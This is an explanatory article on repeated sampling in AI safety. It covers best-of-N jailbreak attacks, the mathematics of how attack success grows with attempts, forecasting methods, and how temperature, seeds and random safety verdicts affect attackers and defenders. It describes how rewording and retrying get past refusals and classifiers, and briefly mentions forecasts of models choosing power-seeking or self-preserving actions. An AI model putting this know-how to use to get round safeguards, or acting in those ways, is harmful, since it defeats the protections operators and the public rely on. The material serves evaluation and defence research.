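# Repeated sampling by attackers and defenders of AI systems

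## Attempts, safeguards and the two uses of repeated sampling

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most services build some randomness into the choice, so the same request can produce different answers. Repeated sampling means drawing many answers to the same request and keeping one that suits the purpose. An attacker who wants forbidden help, for instance with a weapon, can retry a refused request until one try gets through. A defender, such as the company that runs the model, can draw several answers in private and release only one that it judges safe.

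An attempt is one request to the protected system and the one result that comes back. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced attackers' use of repeated sampling under that name. Jailbreaking means getting past a model's safeguards. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries a harmful request up to N times, usually with small random variations, and keeps the first success.

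### How a model chooses its words

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains that temperature is a number that adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Low temperatures widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and high temperatures narrow it. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

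A hypothetical example shows why temperature matters for safety. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request with only two opening words, one that begins a refusal, with probability 97%, and one that begins an answer, with probability 3%. At temperature 1, the model starts to answer 3% of the time. The rate falls to about 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 15% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always refuses. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens and can still refuse after starting to comply. Even so, Alotaibi and Ahmed, drawing on earlier work, note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) that safety behaviour depends mainly on the probabilities of the first few tokens.

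The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In principle, fixing the seed makes an answer repeatable at any temperature. Cohere, a company that lets customers set the seed, tells them that the same seed returns the same tokens unless the model has been updated. Microsoft is more cautious in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*. In its example, three requests for a story about the origin of the universe give three different stories without a fixed seed. With the seed fixed, two of the three match word for word and the third diverges after two sentences.

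Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same request. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, 1,000 identical requests to a large open model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because of server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded totals. These small differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the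 standard software.

This randomness can change a refusal into an answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each at four temperatures with five seeds. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the twenty runs. The share of requests whose label changed between seeds averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

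These figures probably overstate the danger. Much of the movement is between refusals and hedged partial answers, and counting the partial answers as refusals cuts the overall average from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, responses to requests for copyrighted text varied most, and responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied. Still, the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, even when the attack has worked before. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent prompts that had succeeded once, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Success is therefore described by a per-attempt success rate, written p, which is the probability that a single attempt at a given harmful request succeeds.

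### The layers an attempt meets

The innermost safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A service can add gates around the model, which are separate classifiers that pass or block a request or an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them built at the AI company Anthropic. One checks the incoming request, and the other scores the answer token by token as the model generates it and stops the output if the score crosses a threshold.

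Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they screen every exchange with a cheap classifier first and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Similar safeguards now run in commercial products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, runs classifiers both on requests and on answers as they are written.

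A self-check differs in that the protected model itself judges whether the request or its answer is harmful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, studied one that wraps each request in an instruction to assess it before responding. They point out that a separate classifier with fixed settings always gives the same text the same verdict (safe or harmful), whereas a self-check written at the model's ordinary temperature is sampled randomly. Each retry therefore redraws the safety decision along with the answer.

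To succeed, an attempt has to pass every layer, and it is tempting to multiply the layers' failure rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact expression for two layers that see the same input. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

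One experiment put seven safeguards around an older open model. The results did not show that any two safeguards shared weaknesses beyond what would be expected from the varying difficulty of the requests and the noise of the attack. However, wherever the comparison was precise enough to detect a difference, the full stack let through more attacks than predicted from separate measurements of each layer. It also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A research stack may behave differently from a commercial service, but the result is a reason to measure p on the whole system rather than compute it from the parts.

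### What the attacker can see and do

The attacker considered here is a customer of a hosted service who sends requests and sees only answers and refusals. Zhang and colleagues use the standard "black-box" version, in which the attacker cannot see the model's probabilities or internal workings, may resubmit a request up to N times, and needs one success. This threat model excludes someone who has downloaded an open model, because they can run it without the gates.

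Refusals carry some information. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, such as biology or cybersecurity. The refusal can come before any text or partway through an answer. The documented fields don't include a score showing how close the request came to passing.

How much customers can control the randomness varies by service. Cohere lets them choose a seed, while Anthropic has rejected any non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 5 since the model launched on June 30, 2026.

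### The odds over N independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 99% after 500. The first success takes 100 attempts on average (1/p). An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance.

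| Per-attempt success rate | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

When p is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on the product of p and N. If a defender cuts p tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps when attempts are limited, but mostly just delays an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing.

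Researchers usually report the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They call this share coverage or write it as ASR@N, where ASR stands for "attack success rate".

### One success against uniform safety

The defender's counterpart is best-of-n selection, written with a lowercase n to distinguish it from the attacker's number. The service draws n candidate answers and releases the one a checker judges safest. If none is acceptable, it can abstain. The same multiplication now helps the defender. If each candidate is independently unsafe with probability u, all n are unsafe with probability u^n, and only in that case does a perfect checker fail to find a safe answer.

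The two procedures have very different goals, though. The attacker picks the target, can switch to another request when one keeps failing, and can discard every failure. The defender needs every released answer to be safe, including the response to an attacker's five-hundredth attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe this mismatch statistically, noting that a repeat attacker experiences the maximum over the attempts, while safety results report the mean. A safeguard that stops 99% of single attempts looks strong on a test that tries each request once, but by the formula it is nearly useless against 500 independent attempts.

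An attacker may need more than one success to cause the gravest harms. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to build a chemical or biological weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to the great majority of a long series of questions. If there are eight questions and each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each has only about a 3% chance of getting all eight answered. With 500 attempts at each, the chance is 95%. A long task therefore protects well against a patient amateur with a small budget, but much less well against one with a large budget.

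A service could reach perfect safety by refusing everything, so each safeguard must also be judged by how many harmless requests it blocks. The 2025 gates raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited their use in practice. The successor system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues still acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust, so p is small but above zero.

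### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one value of p, but p varies widely across real requests. On one target model, Zhang and colleagues found that a gate stopped 95.6% of individual attempts. If the remaining 4.4% had been spread evenly across requests, an attacker with 100 independent attempts per request would have broken about 99 requests in 100. The attacker broke 10 in 100. A self-check on the same model stopped more of the individual attempts, 99.8%, but the attacker broke 12 requests in 100. How the odds grow with N therefore depends on how success is distributed across requests, which can't be determined from an average over single attempts.

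Repeated attempts may also not be independent. Zhang and colleagues found that a hundred attempts in an early version of their experiment were really the same attempt repeated, because the prompt never changed and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They now recommend counting the distinct responses as a routine check.

An attacker also has to be able to tell when an attempt has worked. Sharma and colleagues point out that a non-expert typically cannot verify a confident set of instructions, and a wrong answer that looks right ends the search early. The defender's checker has a similar difficulty when it has to pick out the safe candidate.

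At Anthropic, even a refused attempt counts against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer may send in a given time. The company also bills for refusals in some categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention.

Failed attempts can also produce evidence against the attacker. At p = 1%, an attacker fails an average of 99 times before the first success, and each failure caught by a safeguard can produce a flag, a record that the interaction was classified as harmful. Whether those flags stop the attacker before the hundredth attempt depends on whether the service reviews each flag separately or considers all the flags from an account, or a group of linked accounts, together.

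## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Research on this question largely starts from a paper that Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024 and later published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, up to 10,000 times, with random variations, on eight text models. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers reviewed by hand every answer it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

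On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 varied attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 it succeeded on 78%. With 10,000 attempts, it also succeeded on 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where plain requests had never succeeded. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current services and are of less lasting interest than the pattern of growth.

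Success grew quickly at first and then slowly. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the successes came within the first 100 of 10,000 attempts. Over 500 attempts, randomly varied text requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same plain request repeated unchanged, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted most of their results:

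−log(ASR) = aN^(−b).

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. A power law is a relation in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. The exponent b was similar for many models, but a varied widely. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the 41% and 78% points has a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The same curve would reach only about 88% at 100,000 attempts.

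Hughes and colleagues also used the fit to forecast success within 10,000 attempts from only the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. In similar tests with requests presented as images and as speech, the errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack ended up most successful, and a forecast that is too low is more dangerous for a defender than one that is too high.

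### Why the curve rises so slowly

The attack broke 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If every request had the same probability p of being broken on each attempt, the share broken after N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. The 41% result would then imply a p of about 0.5%, and 99.5% of requests would have been broken within 1,000 attempts.

The discrepancy arises because some requests are much harder than others. Take a hypothetical test set in which half the requests have p = 10% and half have p = 0.01%. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that p, 100 attempts at each would break 99% of them. In the mixed set, 100 attempts at each break nearly all the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones, or about half the total. Even 10,000 attempts break only 82%. The easy requests account for almost all of the average, but they are soon broken,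 and further growth then depends on the hard ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this mixture produces a power law. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the formula. The average of that chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly if enough of them have a p very close to zero. They found this long tail of hard requests in the HarmBench data for every model except Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. That model had also not followed the power law, which makes the explanation considerably more convincing.

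The number of attempts an attack needs seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each had needed, and the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with an added defence called circuit breaking, which apparently protected against a different set of requests.

### A formula for requests of unequal difficulty

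Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method, which they call SABER. They assume that each request has its own fixed p and that attempts at it are independent. They also assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape, and the density at p is proportional to

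p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1).

When α is below 1, the requests pile up near p = 0.

A request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the share of all requests that survive, one multiplies the density by (1 − p)^N and integrates over p. The product is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β+N−1), which is another Beta curve with β + N in place of β. The integral therefore has an exact value:

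share unbroken after N attempts = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The unbroken share therefore falls as a power of N, with exponent α. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so the result matches the curve that Hughes and colleagues found empirically, with b equal to α.

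Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. These values are a convenient example and don't describe any real model. The average p is α/(α+β), or about 9%.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken, Beta(0.4, 4) | Requests broken if every p = 9% | Average p of the unbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% | 0.04% |
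| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.004% |

Progress slows because the remaining requests are harder to break, as the last column shows. After 1,000 attempts at each request, the next attempt at an unbroken one has a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding. At large N, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 60% of the remaining requests. Breaking 99% of all requests would take about 370,000 attempts at each, compared with 49 if p were 9% for every request.

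With a smaller α, more requests have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, and the attack success rate grows more slowly at large N. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

### Forecasting from a small test

An evaluator who wants to know the success rate within 1,000 attempts may be able to run only 100 per request. If the evaluator puts each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, a request that failed all 100 times counts as unbreakable, even though its true p might be 0.5%. SABER instead fits α and β to the success counts of all the requests together. It then multiplies the share of requests left unbroken in the test by (100/N)^α to estimate the share still unbroken after N attempts.

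Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. When they attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random text variations, for example, the actual success rate was 92.6%, while SABER's forecast was 89.4% and the obvious approach's was 77.2%. With the other judge, the same attack produced SABER's largest error, about six points.

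The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. Using 200 attempts per request, it estimated about 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results for a small test. But they cover only one set of requests and two fairly weak models without separate gates, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

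Testing each request only once can mislead defenders about which attack is more effective over many attempts. A model trained to write attack text did better than simple random variations on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the random variations had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by combining methods. With random variations alone, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added a second known jailbreak, they reached the same success rate with 274. A curve measured for one attack is therefore at best a lower bound on what a better attacker could do with the same number of attempts.

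### The dispute over the curve's shape

Whether the power law continues at larger N matters because evaluators rarely test as many attempts as a determined attacker could make. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it can give way to something faster. They studied attacks that add specially crafted text to a harmful request before drawing many answers. Without the added text, or when its effect was weak, the unbroken share fell as a power of N. With a strong attack on a small model, it fell as

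C N^(−ν) e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are fitted constants. The exponential factor eventually dominates.

In Halder and colleagues' theory, μ is zero and the power law continues if some requests remain arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success per attempt, the exponential factor appears, with μ roughly equal to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1%, fewer than 1 request in 20,000 would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts on each. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law under attack, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it.

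Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the Beta distribution. Biroli made 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off. At an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts succeeds on only about a fifth of the requests that had resisted so far, compared with 99% at an exponent of 2. Biroli's explanation is that there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution of p would predict, so an attacker runs out of them sooner.

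Biroli attributes the switch to exponential decay to the finite size of the test set. Once N is large enough to have broken nearly every other request, the remaining failures come from the hardest one alone. If each attempt on that request succeeds with probability p, it resists all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which decays exponentially whatever the wider population of requests looks like. Biroli checked this by recalculating the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request dominated the remaining failures, which happened later in larger subsets.

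This is good evidence that a benchmark can produce an exponential turn by itself, but it doesn't show what happens under the crafted-text attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Crafted text makes requests easier to break, probably including the hardest, so results on a finite test set would turn exponential earlier even if no true minimum existed. A true minimum would produce the same pattern in a single test set. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to repeat the crafted-text attack on larger and larger test sets and see whether the turn keeps moving. Biroli did this only for random variations, and the theory excludes attacks that optimise their text step by step.

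The rising exponent is the more worrying possibility for forecasts, because a power law fitted to a small test would then overestimate how many requests still have not succeeded at large N. Forecasts in the other experiments also tended to underestimate attack success. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success ended up high, and SABER's were below the true figure in nine of its twelve cases.

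### Varied requests and repeated answers

An attacker can try a new variation of the request or ask for another answer to a variation already tried. Biroli counts these separately, with N variations and M answers to each, for NM attempts in total.

The model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over an energy barrier. The chance that one answer to one variation is harmful is

p = e^(−A − H/T),

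with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and stays the same however the attacker varies it. H is an extra barrier, drawn at random for each new variation, and T is the temperature. Five fitted numbers describe a language model: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a second quantity that sets how high H tends to be, and the correlation between the two.

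The probability that the attack fails in all M answers to one variation is (1 − p)^M. Averaging this over the possible variations, raising the result to the power N and averaging again over requests gives the share of requests that remain unbroken.

While M is small, the model predicts that success depends only on the product NM, so ten answers to each of 100 variations should do about as well as one answer to each of 1,000. Once M passes roughly e to the power of the average A, further answers to the same variation add little, because a variation with a high H fails almost every time and only a new variation brings a new value of H. On Biroli's fitted values, that threshold is about 2 answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 and 9 for two Qwen models and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Five hundred attempts may therefore be much less effective than 500 independent ones if the attacker uses most of them on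 a few variations.

Another prediction is that, if two models have the same average barrier, attacks on the one whose requests vary more in difficulty will succeed more often with a few attempts but less often with very many, because some of its barriers are far above the average. Few companies would choose this variation deliberately, since attackers would succeed on the easy requests almost immediately.

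Biroli tested the theory on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For the two Qwen models with safety training, its forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations were off by a factor of about 1.2, while forecasts from SABER's Beta distribution were off by factors of 1.7 and 2. On the smaller of these two models, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. Their accuracy differed only once fewer than 1 request in 1,000 remained unbroken, when an error of a factor of 2 changes the predicted success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

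The forecasts also required three times as many attempts as the run they were meant to predict. They used 100 variations with 300 answers to each, or 30,000 attempts per request, compared with 10,000 in the run itself. SABER's accuracy from 100 attempts is more useful to an evaluator with a limited budget.

The results have two further limits. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer of a hosted service cannot do, although a check with ordinary text changes gave the same structure. The main judge was also very quick to count answers as harmful. In a human audit on one model, only 14% of the answers the judge flagged were actually harmful. The forecasts held up with a stricter judge, but the absolute success rates are not rates of real harm.

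### Many different queries instead of many retries

Risk also grows with the number of people using a service, even if nobody retries anything. Customers send a popular model billions of queries a day, and a failure too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 queries can still occur many times in a week. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this kind of growth. Each distinct query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing a given harmful behaviour, and the chance that at least one of n queries does so is

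1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance together have a 63% chance of at least one failure. No single query looks dangerous.

When an attacker retries a fixed list of requests in a best-of-N attack, the hardest requests determine how the success rate behaves at large N. The arithmetic is similar for a whole deployment, but the risk there often comes mainly from the few queries most likely to succeed. Measuring the hard requests precisely therefore does little to predict the easiest query that somebody will eventually send.

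Jones and colleagues therefore estimate pᵢ for each query in a small test and keep the ten highest values. They convert each to −log(−log pᵢ) and plot it against the logarithm of the number of queries, where the extreme values should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 queries gives an estimate of the highest pᵢ among 100,000.

The test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save money, it mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than of any useful one. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of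 magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

In a smaller experiment, researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. That question is closer to what a company would want to know before a release.

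The same method applies when there is no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. They forecast the probability that the model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under the worst set. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in practice.

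The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a typical test to billions of queries a day. They also relied on future queries resembling those in the test, which won't be the case if attackers learn from their failures and change their approach.

### Attempt counts in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards have given attack success rates at several attempt counts, mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. These rates measure how often agents are hijacked rather than how often models answer harmful requests, so they are not directly comparable with the HarmBench results.

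On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt in every case had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The measured rate is close to this at ten attempts but well below it at 100, as expected when some cases are much harder than others.

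The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that attack success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

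Other leading developers published much less than Anthropic. VentureBeat later compared safety documents from four companies. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported results from a benchmark without repeated attempts.

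Resistance has probably improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. But it also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions, apparently in other settings.

Even when a company states the number of attempts, the success rate it reports may not be the chance of at least one success within that many attempts. In one test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded. A share of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded on every attempt in 1% of the environments, or exactly once in each environment.

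## Randomness in answers and in safety verdicts

Repeated attempts can differ in three ways. The attacker can change the wording of the request, the model can write a different answer to the same wording, and a safeguard can reach a different verdict on the same text. If none of these changes, the second attempt has the same result as the first. Biroli's model includes separate counts of wordings and answers but has no term for a verdict that varies.

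Attackers choose the wording of their prompts, but the company running the service controls most of the randomness in answers and safety verdicts, and could in principle remove it.

### The Nag Factor

The case against random verdicts is older than best-of-N jailbreaking. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). Some defences add random noise to each image before classifying it, to drown out any tampering. Lucas and colleagues considered an attacker who submits the same tampered image repeatedly and needs only one misclassification. They called this attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

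Suppose a random classifier gives the right verdict on some input with probability q, and draws fresh noise each time. As before, the probabilities multiply, so it is right N times in a row with probability q^N. At q = 99%, it is right on all of 100 identical tries only 37% of the time.

Now suppose the defender draws the noise once and reuses it. The classifier is then either right on all 100 tries or wrong on all 100. Across many inputs that each have q = 99%, the fixed version gets about 99% right on the first try, the same as the random version, and still has about 99% right after 100 tries. Since q^N is smaller than q whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the random version always does worse against this attacker.

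Keeping the noise fixed therefore concentrates the errors on a few inputs. The attacker succeeds with the same 1% of inputs every time, instead of eventually succeeding with nearly all of them. Anyone who finds one of these inputs can reuse and share it.

The argument covers only exact repeats. If the attacker submits N different versions of the input and a fixed classifier's verdicts on them were independent, it too would block all of them with probability q^N. How much a fixed classifier helps depends on how often its verdict stays the same when the wording changes.

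Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes to simulate repeated tries. The random version lost accuracy with every extra try, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level, even with 100 copies per vote, the number the defence's designers used.

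They also tried a stronger attacker, who knows how the defence works and adjusts the image step by step to defeat it. For two of their three defences, fixing the noise made little difference. With the voting defence, the fixed and random versions performed alike with about five or more noisy copies.

The third defence, called purification, adds noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise along with any tampering. Under attack, it classified 67% of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Fully random noise raised this to 88%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness.

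Lucas and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, but a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with their broader statement that fixing a defence does not reduce its robustness. The test may explain some of the gap, because noise that changes between steps can confuse an attack that works by small improvements. Researchers overcame an earlier random defence by building its random changes into the attack, so a better attack might have lowered the 88%. Still, a single fixed pattern was clearly the easiest target, which is the paper's best evidence against its own recommendation.

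### What temperature zero achieves

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give roughly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, much as fixed noise makes safety verdicts repeatable. Hughes and colleagues reran their attack at temperature zero on every text model they tested. Success within 10,000 attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. The attack varied the wording, so the model still received a new prompt each time. When they sent the same plain request 500 times at temperature zero, success hardly rose. Temperature zero therefore hinders an attacker who repeats the same request much more than one who rewords it.

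They also re-sent wordings that had already worked, 100 times each. At temperature 1, the share of repeats that worked ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, the range was 15% to 52%. (The paper's averages are inconsistent, since one caption gives 47% at temperature zero while the figures for the individual models average 33%.) Lowering the temperature to zero changed the averages little, but it split the wordings into those that worked nearly every time and those that nearly always failed, so an attacker who has found one of the reliable wordings can reuse it with few retries.

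In Larsen's experiment on small open models, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5% at temperature zero to 24% at temperature 1 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 5% to 13% on Gemma 3 12B. On Qwen 3 8B, most of the increase came between temperature zero and 0.3. Yet the models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that the more random answers were less coherent. A higher temperature can thus lower the average rate of harmful answers while making the outcomes of more requests unpredictable, which would look like an improvement in a test that tries each request once.

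Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the label from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. This is enough sampling to learn what a model usually does, but far too little to represent an attacker who keeps retrying, because a request that the model answers once in 50 attempts will normally be labeled as refused.

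Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all randomness from hosted models, because server load can change an answer, as Thinking Machines showed. Hughes and colleagues also saw commercial services vary at temperature zero. They attributed this to rounding and to spreading the work over many machines, and thought it contributed little to their results compared with the changes in wording. Larsen's temperature-zero figures don't show how much this randomness helps an attacker, because they mix server noise with the labelling model's mistakes. On one model, the labelling model caused at least 9 of the 81 changed labels.

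### When each retry redraws the verdict

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains when the safety verdict is random. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench for every combination of model and defence. GPT-5-mini judged the answers.

For their main comparison, they rewrote each request using a published encoding that disguises its purpose, then sent the same text 100 times. Only the model's answer and, with some defences, the safety verdict could vary between attempts.

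SAGE and SelfDefend both ask a language model whether a request is harmful. SAGE is the self-check described earlier, in which the protected model gives its verdict and its answer in a single response. SelfDefend asks a separate model, which always runs at temperature 0. The table compares how many of 100 requests led to a successful attack under each method, with the protected model at temperature 1 and at temperature 0.

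| Protected model | No defence | SAGE (verdict redrawn) | SelfDefend (verdict fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

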